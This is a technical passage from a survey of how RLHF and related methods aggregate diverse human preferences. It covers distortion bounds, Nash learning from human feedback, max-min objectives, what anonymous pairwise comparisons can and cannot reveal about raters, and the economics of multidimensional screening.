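The proof constructs a group whose comparisons give no information about which response is best. At temperature 5, suppose 32% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 68% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.2. The minority almost always picks the special response and the majority picks it 27% of the time, so overall it is chosen in half of its comparisons. Every other pair also splits evenly, so nothing in the data distinguishes the special response from the rest. Its average utility is 0.32, compared with 0.14 for the others,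 a ratio of about 2.3. As the majority's utility for the other responses shrinks and the minority's share is adjusted to keep the comparisons evenly split, the ratio rises to 2.53. If there are many responses, a method that guesses will almost never find the special one.

With two or more comparisons per user, a method might find it by looking at which choices come from the same person. Even then, the bound applies to a large class of methods that includes RLHF.

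RLHF has higher distortion than the minimum. Without a constraint keeping the policy close to the reference policy, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the expression above, which is about 6.4 at temperature 5. Still without the constraint, its worst-case distortion at high temperatures is at least about $\kappa$, roughly twice the minimum. When the policy must stay close to the reference, the distortion can grow exponentially with the temperature.

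The exponential case arises when most comparisons involve a response that the policy can hardly ever give. At temperature 5, suppose 97% of users value response $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.2 and $b$ at 0, while 3% value $b$ at 1 and the others at 0. Response $b$ then beats $c$ 3.6% of the time, and $a$ beats $c$ 3.2% of the time. If $c$ is well over a hundred times as common in the data as $a$ or $b$, comparisons with $c$ determine the scores, and $b$ ranks above $a$. This would do no harm if the policy could give $c$, which has the highest score. But if the reference policy almost never produces $c$ and the KL limit is tight enough, the policy has to choose between $a$ and $b$. It chooses $b$, with an average utility of 0.03 instead of 0.19.

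*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later analysis by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, attributes the exponential growth to this mismatch between the compared responses and the reference policy. When the two distributions match and the developer caps extreme rewards, the distortion of RLHF grows only in proportion to the temperature, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor. When they differ, the paper finds a moderate loss unless the mismatch is extreme. In the standard pipeline, raters compare responses produced by the reference policy, so the exponential result mainly matters for developers who reuse comparisons of other models' outputs.

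### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, does without a score for each response. It trains a model to predict the probability that people prefer one response to another, and then looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a rater prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, and no opponent beats it more than half the time. In the three-group cycle, it gives X, Y and Z each a third of the time. If one response beats every other by majority, the solution always gives that response. In practice, the game also penalizes both policies for moving away from the reference policy.

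NLHF achieves the minimum distortion exactly, whichever comparisons the developer sampled and however close to the reference the policy must stay. The proof by Gölz and colleagues is short. For utilities between 0 and 1, a straight-line bound on the logistic curve gives

$$\sigma(\kappa(u-v)) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \kappa\,(L u - \ell v), \qquad L = \tfrac14,\quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\kappa)-\frac12}{\kappa}.$$

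Let $u$ be the utility of a response from the Nash policy and $v$ the utility of one from the best possible policy. The Nash policy wins at least half of these comparisons, so the left side is at least zero on average. So $L$ times the Nash policy's average utility is at least $\ell$ times the best policy's average utility. The ratio of the best policy's average utility to the Nash policy's is therefore at most $L/\ell$, which equals the lower bound for all methods.

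NLHF's worst-case guarantee does not make it better in every case. In the example above, NLHF always gives the medium summary because raters choose it over each of the others 50.3% of the time. Like RLHF, NLHF works from choice probabilities, which only partly reflect how strongly people feel.

Liu, Long and colleagues argue that Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) can preserve minority preferences, since it mixes several responses whenever no single response beats all the others by majority. They show that under random rankings, the probability that such a winner exists goes to zero as the number of responses grows. But NLHF mixes only when there is no such winner, so it can still ignore a minority. If 51% of users share one ranking, their favourite beats every other response, and the other 49% have no influence. When the policy does mix, each user gets a response drawn at random rather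 than the one they wanted.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that lets the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. The method matches the optimal distortion bound for every named group at once, even when the groups overlap. The paper tests it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using the ratings as utilities and simulating one noiseless comparison per person. The worst-served of six groups had an average distortion of 1.28 with NLHF, 1.12 with a coffee picked at random, and 1.08 with the new method. Compared with the random pick, NLHF raised average utility for the population but lowered it for several groups. The theoretical bound is infinite when comparisons have no noise, so the losses were far below the worst case. The method requires the developer to know each user's groups, both in training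 and in use.

### Serving the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, object to a single reward on behalf of minorities. They compare the policy that standard RLHF produces with the policy that would be best for a particular group $u$. Their impossibility theorem puts a lower limit on the reward that the group loses:

$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; C\,\epsilon\,\big(1-\eta(u)\big).$$

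Here $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the feedback, and $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are. Some other group's preferences are further from this group's than from anyone else's, and $\epsilon$ is the size of that gap. The constant $C$ depends on the KL penalty and on the features the model uses to calculate rewards. The guaranteed loss is therefore largest for small groups with distinctive preferences.

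"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result. If two groups want different answers to the same prompt, no single policy can give both their favourite, however the developer combines their rewards. The experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues is more troubling, because its groups had compatible preferences. In a task based on film reviews, the majority cared only that the text was positive, and the minority cared only that it was concise. A short, positive review would have satisfied everyone, but the trained model wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness.

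To address this, they first learn a separate reward model for each group with expectation–maximisation, which alternates between estimating which group the feedback came from and refitting each group's model. They then train one policy to maximise the reward of the group that does worst, $\max_\pi \min_u \mathbb{E}[r_u(x,y)]$, with the usual KL penalty. This prevents the policy from sacrificing one group for a small gain to a larger group, though it does not remove the conflict between them.

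Shirali and colleagues argue that this objective is not well defined. Comparisons do not fix the zero point of any group's rewards, so adding a constant to any group's rewards should not change how a sound combining rule ranks responses. The effect of moving from one response to another must therefore depend only on how much each group's reward changes. If the responses cover a wide enough range of rewards and the rule is continuous or monotone, only an affine rule, a weighted sum of the groups' rewards plus a constant, satisfies this. They choose the average over users because any other weights would count people unequally.

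In the running example, without group C's limit, the lowest value that any group gets is 4.1 from P, 5.9 from Q and 5.6 from R, so the max-min rule picks Q. Adding 3 to all of group B's values, which no comparison could detect, changes these minimums to 5.5, 5.9 and 6.0, so the rule picks R instead. Every answer's average rises by 0.9, so the ranking by average does not change.

The max-min rule thus assumes that rewards have a common zero, since otherwise one cannot say which group is worst off. Its defenders could set this zero by measuring each group's gain over the reference policy. If that policy gives P, Q and R equally often, R is the only answer that leaves no group worse off than before, whatever constant one adds to each group's rewards. This version of the rule would depend on the reference policy, just as the Borda count depends on the other responses in the dataset. The affine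 theorem covers neither rule, because it applies only to rules that judge a response by its own rewards. Distortion also needs a zero, which Gölz and colleagues assume, because adding a constant to every utility changes the ratio.

Averaging assumes that a unit of reward means the same for every group. But the Bradley–Terry model infers the size of rewards from choice frequencies, so a group that chooses more consistently has more influence on the average, even if its members have no more at stake. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of rule is a social question as well as a technical one, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Neither rule can be applied using the pooled labels alone. Max-min needs separate rewards for each group, and Shirali and colleagues prove that even the ranking by average reward cannot be learned without information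 about who gave which label.

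## What can comparison data never reveal about the raters?

Some of the errors described so far come from the model. In the running example, 70% of raters prefer R to Q but the fitted scores predict 73%, and a more flexible model could remove that error. But some information about the raters is missing from the data, so no model can recover it. RLHF data is usually anonymous, meaning that the comparisons are stored without a record of which rater made them. A fact about the raters is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. Many facts a developer would like to know are not identifiable from anonymous comparisons.

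### What anonymous comparisons determine

Anonymous data determine the share of comparisons that each response won, for each prompt and pair of responses that raters compared. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) calls the full set of these shares the conditional preference distribution. More data make the shares more precise but add nothing else about preferences.

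They also work out when Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the shares. Let $p(y,y')$ be the share of comparisons that $y$ wins against $y'$. Suitable scores exist if and only if some positive function $h$ satisfies

$$\frac{p(y,y')}{p(y',y)} = \frac{h(y)}{h(y')}$$

for every pair that raters compared, and the score is then $\log h$. The condition holds if a developer draws the preferred responses to each prompt from one source and the rejected ones from another, independently. It can fail when someone writes each preferred response by editing the rejected one.

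If no reward function reproduces the actual preference shares, training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to those shares in KL divergence, with more weight on pairs that raters compared more often. In a simulation with about 131,000 comparisons, the average error in the predicted shares was 2.8 percentage points when the true preferences had the Bradley–Terry form and 6.6 points when they did not. A model that predicts each pair separately, as in Nash learning from human feedback, does not have this problem.

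But even the exact shares don't determine what the raters are like. Suppose that 60% of raters rank the three answers R, P, Q, another 30% rank them Q, P, R, and the last 10% P, R, Q. This population produces the same shares as the running example for all three pairs, so no amount of anonymous pairwise data could distinguish the two. Yet R is the favourite of 60% of raters here and only 30% in the running example. A population of identical raters who choose at random with the right probabilities would also produce the same data.

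### How often raters disagree, and why

This ambiguity matters because raters often disagree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, while two people flipping coins would agree 50% of the time. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of about 63% for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and notes that substantial disagreement remains in HelpSteer3-Preference, a more recent dataset, even after careful filtering.

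*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets with several labels per pair: MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. It counts a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did. In 11% and 15% of all pairs, respectively, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The original public release of HelpSteer2 omits pairs with high disagreement, so developers who use it see less disagreement than the raters expressed.

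Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have more than one cause.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors, including made-up facts | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
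| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements between raters reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred the causes from the responses. Each pair also went to several different raters, so the labels don't show whether any one rater would make the same choice again.

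The scores from standard reward models barely reflect these disagreements. The researchers trained one such model on HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings. On a five-point scale, it predicted an average gap between the two responses of 1.57 points when raters agreed and 1.34 points when raters had significant preferences in both directions.

### Three explanations for an even split

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three populations of raters that would split evenly between two answers. Every rater might be unsure and choose at random from one occasion to the next. Raters might form two equal camps that firmly favour different answers. Or nobody might have a preference, and raters pick at random because the form requires a choice. A developer would want to average out the noise in the first case, personalise the model in the second, and ask for more information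 in the third.

In the researchers' model, a rater has one of three reactions to a pair: +1 for preferring the first answer, −1 for preferring the second, and 0 for neither. The last covers ties, abstentions, refusals and answers that the rater can't compare. When the form requires a choice, a rater whose reaction is 0 flips a fair coin. Let $m$ be a rater's average reaction to the pair and $a$ the probability that their reaction is 0. Both depend on the rater's type. Across all raters, define

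$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[m], \qquad \tau = \mathrm{Var}(m), \qquad \alpha = \mathbb{E}[a].$$

Here $\mu$ is the average direction of preference, $\alpha$ is the share of reactions that favour neither answer, and $\tau$ is persistent disagreement, or how much raters' stable leanings differ, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A randomly selected rater chooses the first answer with probability $(1+\mu)/2$. Anonymous choices therefore identify $\mu$ but not $\tau$ or $\alpha$, which don't appear in the formula. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the values compatible with a given $\mu$ are exactly those that satisfy

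$$0 \le \alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

For an even split, $\mu$ is 0. The unsure population then has $\tau = 0$ and $\alpha = 0$, the two camps have $\tau = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, and the population with no preferences has $\tau = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$.

Uneven splits are ambiguous too. In the running example, 70% of raters choose P over Q, so $\mu$ is 0.4. All raters there follow their own rankings, so $\tau$ is 0.84, the highest value possible with this split. But 70% would also choose P if 40% firmly preferred it and the other 60% chose at random with equal odds. Then $\tau$ would be 0.24, $\alpha$ would be 0.6, and no rater would prefer Q, whereas 30% do in the running example.

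It is optimistic to assume that raters without a preference flip a fair coin. If they tend to pick the longer answer, for instance, even $\mu$ is not identifiable. Suppose 20% of raters prefer P, 30% prefer Q, and the other 50% have no preference but always pick P because it is longer. P again wins 70% of the comparisons, although more raters prefer Q.

### Asking twice and allowing abstention

Putting the same question to the same rater twice makes $\tau$ identifiable. Let $Y$ be +1 if a rater chooses the first answer and −1 if they choose the second. If a rater's two choices are independent once their type is fixed, the product of the choices averages $m^2$ for that rater. Averaging over all raters gives $\mu^2 + \tau$, so

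$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\big[Y^{(1)}Y^{(2)}\big] - \mu^2.$$

The same result has a simpler form in terms of disagreement rates. Two different raters disagree with probability $D_{\text{diff}} = (1-\mu^2)/2$, and one rater contradicts themselves with probability $D_{\text{same}} = (1-\mu^2-\tau)/2$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}}).$$

If different raters disagree 50% of the time and the same rater contradicts themselves 10% of the time, persistent disagreement is 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8.

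Repeated questions don't identify $\alpha$. A value of 0.8 for $\tau$ could come from two equal camps whose members pick their own side about 95% of the time, or from two firm camps that together make up 80% of raters, with the other 20% choosing at random. An "abstain" option would separate these cases, since a fifth of raters would abstain in the second and none in the first. On its own, that option identifies $\mu$ and $\alpha$ but not $\tau$, so a developer who wants all three needs both repeated questions and an abstain option.

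| Population | Anonymous choices | Same rater asked twice | With an "abstain" option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is unsure | 50/50 | Contradicts themselves 50% of the time | 50/50, no abstentions |
| Two firm camps | 50/50 | Never contradicts themselves | 50/50, no abstentions |
| Nobody has a preference | 50/50 | Contradicts themselves 50% of the time | Everyone abstains |

The formula also shows that an agreement rate alone reveals little about persistent disagreement. If two raters agree 63% of the time, the figure for HH-RLHF, they disagree 37% of the time. Average persistent disagreement could be 0, if raters also contradict themselves 37% of the time, or as high as 0.74, if they never contradict themselves.

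Because the formula also holds for averages over many pairs, a developer could estimate a dataset's average $\tau$ by repeating a random sample of questions. Estimating $\tau$ for each pair takes far more data. Suppose a developer personalises when $\tau$ exceeds one threshold and asks for more information when $\alpha$ exceeds another, and the true values lie at least 0.13 from the thresholds. The paper's bound then requires about 36,000 anonymous labels, 9,000 repeated questions and 570 answers with an abstain option to guarantee the right decision on one pair with 95% probability. The bound is conservative. In simulations with the same gap, combining 512 anonymous labels per pair with at most 64 repeated questions and 64 answers with an abstain option reliably led to the right decision. All of the paper's experiments use synthetic data generated from the model in the theorems, so they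 check the mathematics but don't test whether people behave as the model assumes.

Real raters could depart from the model in several ways. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which would make $\tau$ look too high. A rater in a hurry may abstain to save effort. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that persistent disagreement need not be about values, because two raters may consistently interpret the instructions differently.

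A single abstain option also mixes ties with pairs of answers that a rater can't compare. The researchers show that separate options for the two would reveal how common each is. Offering the same rater the abstain option twice would also show whether the same people keep abstaining, and whether they lean towards one answer when they do choose.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study graded labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", with a middle level for raters who find two responses about equal or are unsure. Their method divides the range of possible reward differences into intervals, one for each label, and learns the boundaries from the data. It uses information about strength of preference that a forced choice omits, and it predicts new labels to within one level about 85% of the time. But it assumes that all raters share one reward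 and one set of boundaries, so it can't distinguish raters who have stronger preferences from those who use the stronger labels more readily.

### Choosing among three answers

Even a precise value of $\tau$ shows only how much raters differ on one pair. To serve them differently, a developer needs to know which types of rater exist and how common each type is. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that two-way comparisons cannot identify this distribution of types if each rater makes only one comparison.

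They assume that a rater's reward for a response is a weighted sum of known features, with a private list of weights $w$, and that each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose half of the raters have weights $w$ and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, $-w$. If $d$ is the difference in features between two responses, the share of raters who choose the first is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(w\cdot d) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-w\cdot d) = \tfrac12.$$

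Every pair splits evenly, whatever $w$ is, so the data look the same whether the two halves of the raters have strong opposing views, mild opposing views or no views.

Asking each rater to pick the best of three responses solves the problem. Suppose half of the raters give rewards of 3, 0 and −3 to a formal, a neutral and a chatty answer, and the other half give −3, 0 and 3. In two-way comparisons, each answer wins half the time against each of the others, just as it would if nobody cared about tone. In three-way choices, these raters pick the neutral answer only about 5% of the time, whereas indifferent raters would pick it a third of the time. A three-way choice would also distinguish the running example from the population with the same pairwise percentages, because R would be the top choice of 30% of raters in one and 60% in the other.

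The general result is a 2012 econometrics theorem by Jeremy Fox and colleagues, which Chidambaram and colleagues apply to RLHF. With at least three options, one choice from each of infinitely many raters identifies the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires that the responses vary enough in every feature, that raters' weights be unrelated to which responses they see, and that extreme weights be sufficiently rare. Chidambaram and colleagues call such choices ternary preferences. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term differently, for comparisons of two responses in which raters may declare a tie.

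The proof that two-way comparisons fail depends on raters with exactly opposite weights. If every rater values accuracy at least a little, no two raters have opposite weights, so this counterexample does not apply. It fits disagreements about length or tone better, since people can want opposite things there.

Two-way comparisons can also determine each rater's $w$ if each rater makes many of them. For a single rater, the log-odds of choosing one response over another equal $w \cdot d$, so each comparison gives a linear equation in $w$, and sufficiently varied comparisons give enough equations to solve for it. The rater must judge at least as many pairs as there are features, and the developer must know the rater's choice probability for each pair. Reward models use so many features that this would take a very large number of labels from each person.

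Rater types that are identifiable with infinite data can still be hard to find in practice. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated raters with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, who each made one choice among short self-descriptions. They used expectation–maximisation to sort the raters into types and train a model for each. With three-way choices, the best model for each of the two opposite personalities predicted preferences with 58% accuracy, compared with 52% and 55% with two-way choices. Models trained on large amounts of data with the true types known reached 76% and 77%. For the third personality, accuracy was slightly lower with three-way choices (63%) than with two-way choices (65%). The theorem also assumes rewards that are linear in known features, and the researchers leave other kinds of reward model as an open question.

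### Average reward and linked labels

Anonymous comparisons do not even identify the response with the highest average reward, which may be all that some developers need to know. Shirali and colleagues prove this for any continuous curve that links rewards to choices, and their proof needs only two types of rater.

Suppose 60% of raters choose X over Y. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this happens if every rater values X about 0.4 more than Y. It also happens if 82% value X 1 point more and the other 18% value Y 6 points more. The average difference is 0.4 in favour of X in the first case and 0.26 in favour of Y in the second, so the 60% figure can't show whether raters value X or Y more on average.

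Recording which labels came from the same person helps. From pairs of linked labels, which may concern different prompts, a developer can train a model that predicts how one rater's choices go together. That model can then estimate the probability $J_1$ that a rater would choose $y_2$ over $y_1$ twice in a row, and the probability $J_2$ that they would choose $y_2$ first and $y_1$ second. Nobody actually has to answer the same question twice. Since $J_1 + J_2$ is the overall probability of choosing $y_2$, the quantity $J_1 - (J_1+J_2)^2$ measures how much this probability varies between raters. It equals $\tau/4$ in the notation of Saravanan and colleagues. Dividing by the squared slope of the logistic curve gives an estimate of $V$, the variance of the reward difference between raters:

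$$V \approx \frac{J_1 - (J_1+J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2},$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average reward difference. A corrected version of DPO then replaces the usual prediction $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$ with

$$\sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V.$$

Suppose half of the raters value $y_2$ 3 points more than $y_1$ and the other half value it 1 point less. The average difference is 1, so the standard formula predicts that 73% of raters choose $y_2$. In fact 61% do, and fitting a single score to that share gives a difference of only 0.45. With the true variance, $V = 4$, the corrected formula predicts 55%, which is 6 percentage points too low instead of 12 too high. In a simulation with three types of rater, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise response, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward. Shirali and colleagues also prove that no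 M-estimator, a broad class of methods that includes maximum likelihood, can reliably estimate $V$ from anonymous data.

If one rater of each type labels every pair, it is possible to learn the exact average. In the last example, the two raters would both choose $y_2$ about 25.6% of the time and both choose $y_1$ about 3.5% of the time. The ratio is $e^2$, and dividing the exponent by the number of types gives 1, the true average difference. This works for any number of types because the odds of a unanimous choice are the product of each type's odds. However, it uses only the cases in which the raters agree, which are 29% of the total in the example. For more than three types, Shirali and colleagues prove that any loss function that trains the policy directly and converges to the right answer must discard every case with disagreement.

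The researchers tested this approach by relabelling HH-RLHF with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels correctly ranked responses by average reward in 89.6% of test cases, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous labels. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. The comparison doesn't account for the data lost by discarding labels, because the researchers resampled the three types' choices for each pair until they agreed. As an alternative, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results. This uses every label, but it requires more training and storage, and the developer has to know each rater's type.

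## What does screening theory say about sorting people with a single instrument?

A developer who cannot see raters' weights is in a similar position to a seller who cannot see what customers want. Sellers respond by screening, which means offering choices so that customers reveal their private types by what they choose. The instrument is the quantity a seller uses to sort customers, such as the amount they buy. Economists understand screening well when customers differ in one respect, but it becomes much harder when they differ in several and the seller still has only one instrument.

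### One hidden taste

The standard model comes from a 1978 paper by Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen. A monopolist knows how common each taste is among buyers, but not which buyer has which taste, so it posts a menu of quantities and prices and lets buyers choose. Rochet and Stole (2003), in *The Economics of Multidimensional Screening*, give an example with three buyers and a good that costs nothing to make. The table lists what each extra unit is worth to each buyer and the most profitable price for that unit.

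| Unit | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 | Buyer 3 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 7 | 9 | 11 | 7 |
| 2nd | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| 3rd | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 4th | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 5th | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 6th | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each buyer keeps buying until the next unit costs more than it is worth to them. Buyer 1 takes two units, buyer 2 takes four and buyer 3 takes six, so the seller can identify each buyer by the quantity they take. The seller earns 56, compared with 45 at the best uniform price of 5 per unit.

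The seller gives up revenue to learn the buyers' tastes. If the tastes were visible, the seller could charge each buyer the full value of every unit, for a total of 77. With hidden tastes, buyer 3 gets goods worth 36 for 24, because buyer 3 could always choose a smaller quantity instead. Economists call this gain of 12 an information rent. Buyer 1 also goes without a third unit worth 3 to them, because selling the third unit to all three buyers at 3 would bring in 9, while selling it to two buyers at 5 brings in 10.

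Sorting works here because buyer 3 values every unit at least as much as buyer 2 does, and buyer 2 values every unit at least as much as buyer 1. This is the idea behind the single-crossing condition. If $v(q,\theta)$ is the value of quantity $q$ to a buyer with taste $\theta$, the condition is

$$\frac{\partial^2 v}{\partial q\,\partial\theta} > 0.$$

Under this single-crossing condition, a stronger taste raises the value of the next unit at every quantity, so the demand curves of two buyers never cross. (The name refers to their indifference curves between money and quantity, which cross at most once.) Buyers with stronger tastes therefore never buy less than buyers with weaker ones. The seller usually has to check only that no buyer prefers the option meant for the next type down. With ten types, that is 9 conditions, compared with 90 if every type might imitate every other.

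Rochet (2024), in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*, notes that single crossing fails in most applications, especially when people differ in several ways. The difficulty is that there may be no single ordering of types that holds at every quantity. Rochet and Stole point out that the number of characteristics is not itself the obstacle, since each type in a finite list could always be given a single number.

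### Two hidden characteristics and one quantity

Laffont, Maskin and Rochet (1987), in *Optimal Nonlinear Pricing with Two-Dimensional Characteristics*, studied a monopolist who sells one good to buyers with two hidden characteristics. A buyer values $q$ units at

$$aq - \tfrac12 b q^2,$$

where $a$ is the value per unit at the start and $b$ measures how fast it falls as the buyer gets more. Deneckere and Severinov (2016), in *Multi-Dimensional Screening*, explain why the two can vary separately. Some people who want a lot of a good are rich and hardly notice the price, while others have large families and little money and respond to it strongly.

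At a price of $p$ per unit, a buyer continues until the next unit is worth exactly $p$. That happens when $a - bq = p$, so the buyer takes $q = (a-p)/b$ units. Three buyers would choose as follows:

| Buyer $(a, b)$ | Price 0.5 | Price 1 | Price 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| (5, 2) | 2.25 | 2 | 1.5 |
| (7, 3) | 2.17 | 2 | 1.67 |

At a price of 1, all three buy 2 units, as would any other buyer with $a = 1 + 2b$. Economists call it bunching when different types make the same choice. Their demand curves cross at 2 units, so single crossing fails. The first buyer buys the most when the price is below 1 and the least when it is above 1, so who likes the good most depends on the price.

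A seller can tell the buyers apart by observing what each one purchases at different prices. When the price rises from 1 to 2, each buyer purchases $1/b$ fewer units, which is 1 for the first buyer, 0.5 for the second and 0.33 for the third. A buyer's purchases at two known prices therefore determine $b$, and then $a$, but only if the seller knows that the same person made both purchases. Total sales are 6 units at a price of 1 and 4.17 at a price of 2, but three identical buyers with $a$ of about 4.27 and $b$ of about 1.64 would produce the same totals at every price up to 3. A developer who collects anonymous comparisons faces the same kind of ambiguity.

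A more elaborate price list does not solve the problem. The seller can make the price of the next unit depend on the quantity, as in the first example, but each buyer still makes one choice, which reveals only the value of $a - bq$ at the chosen quantity. This gives one equation for two unknowns, $a$ and $b$. Rochet and Stole note that $a - bq$ captures everything that matters about a buyer at that quantity, but its distribution depends on the prices. The seller can't rank the buyers first and set prices afterwards, because the prices affect the ranking.

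Sometimes sorting isn't worth trying. If $a$ follows an exponential distribution with rate $\lambda$ and is independent of $b$, Rochet and Stole's formula for the best price of the next unit reduces to $c + 1/\lambda$ at every quantity, where $c$ is the cost of making one unit. The seller then charges everyone the same price per unit, however much $b$ varies.

In 1988 Preston McAfee and John McMillan proposed a generalised single-crossing condition to turn such problems back into one-dimensional ones. The condition ensures that the types who choose the same quantity form a straight line or a flat surface, like the line $a = 1 + 2b$ above. The seller can then treat each line as a single type. Deneckere and Severinov show that this method can fail because the lines for two different quantities may cross. For a buyer at the crossing point, the next unit is worth exactly its price at both quantities,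 but one quantity is worse than any near it, and the other may be worse than buying nothing.

Their own method directly identifies which types get the same quantity, assuming only that any two demand curves cross at most once. The solutions can differ from those of the one-dimensional model. For example, the quantity can jump from zero to a substantial amount between nearly identical buyers.

Buyers differ in some ways that no price list of this kind can distinguish. Rochet and Stole discuss buyers who also differ in a fixed cost of buying at all, such as the distance to the shop. This cost affects whether a person buys but not how much, so the seller learns nothing more about it from the quantity. A private budget, another common second characteristic, does affect the amount.

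### Pooling that the seller chooses

The bunching in the last example occurs whatever the seller wants, because one quantity cannot convey two characteristics. Rochet and Choné (1998), in *Ironing, Sweeping, and Multidimensional Screening*, studied sellers with as many instruments as buyers have characteristics. Such a seller could in principle give every type a different product.

With enough instruments, sorting can be easy. Suppose a seller has two goods and two buyers. One buyer has tastes of 3 and 1 for the goods, the other has tastes of 1 and 4, and $q$ units of a good are worth $\theta q - q^2/2$ to someone with taste $\theta$. The seller can offer one bundle with 3 units of the first good and 1 of the second for 5, and another with 1 unit of the first and 4 of the second for 8.5. Each price equals the bundle's full value to its intended buyer, and neither buyer would pay the other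 bundle's price. The seller therefore learns both buyers' types and leaves them no information rent.

When there are many types, however, a profit-seeking seller often prefers to treat some of them alike. Mark Armstrong showed in 1996 that a seller of several goods typically gains by setting prices that some people will not pay. Suppose that buyers value each of two goods at between 1 and 2, that all combinations are equally common, and that the seller offers the goods only as a pair. Everyone buys at a price of 2. Raising the price to 2.1 loses only 0.5% of buyers, since few people have low values for both goods, and revenue per person rises from 2 to 2.09. With a single good worth between 1 and 2, raising the price from 1 to 1.1 would lose 10% of buyers, and revenue per person would fall from 1 to 0.99. In general, a small price rise of $\varepsilon$ gains revenue proportional to $\varepsilon$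 from the buyers who stay, while the share who leave is proportional to $\varepsilon^m$ when buyers have $m$ characteristics. Rochet treats this exclusion as a form of bunching, since the buyers who are priced out all get nothing.

Whether a seller should exclude some buyers depends on how tastes are distributed. Rochet and Stole show that exclusion can disappear if the square of possible tastes is turned by 45 degrees, so that the buyers with the lowest total value lie along a whole edge instead of at one corner. Deneckere and Severinov also find cases where serving everyone is best.

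Rochet and Choné found that bunching extends to people who do buy. In their main example, each buyer wants one unit of a product with two qualities, and buyers' tastes for these qualities are spread evenly over a square. The seller offers a full range of versions to buyers with strong tastes and a limited range to the rest. Rochet reports a version of this problem in which each taste takes one of five values from 1 to 2. Buyers with tastes (1, 1.5), (1.25, 1.25) and (1.5, 1) all get the same product, although they disagree about which quality matters more. Ivar Ekeland and Santiago Moreno-Bromberg later found a mistake in the exact shape of the product range that Rochet and Choné proposed, but buyers with strong tastes were still offered more variety than the rest.

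A second instrument, or a second choice by the same person, can undo mechanical bunching. Bunching that a seller chooses persists as long as it is profitable, because finer sorting would mean giving up revenue elsewhere. A developer who wants to learn raters' weights has no such revenue to protect, although asking more questions costs money, so mainly mechanical bunching applies to reward models.

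### When one index is enough

In some problems, a single number summarises several hidden characteristics. Rochet and Stole begin with a trivial case, in which the buyer's value is $(\theta_1 + \theta_2)q - q^2/2$. The buyer's choice from any menu depends only on the sum of the two tastes, so the seller can treat the sum as the type.

A model by Bruno Biais, David Martimort and Jean-Charles Rochet, which the survey also describes, is less obvious. Investors may buy a risky asset because they believe it is worth more, or because they want to offset a risk they already carry. With standard assumptions about risk, an investor's demand depends only on

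$$\theta_1 - \rho\sigma^2\theta_2,$$

where $\theta_1$ is the investor's estimate of the asset's value, $\theta_2$ is the amount they already hold, $\rho$ is their aversion to risk and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the asset's value. A dealer can't tell from a purchase whether the buyer is well informed or just hedging. The dealer can still set the best prices, because two investors with the same index respond identically to every price list. The buyers in the earlier example have no such index, since the weight on $b$ in $a - bq$ changes with the quantity.

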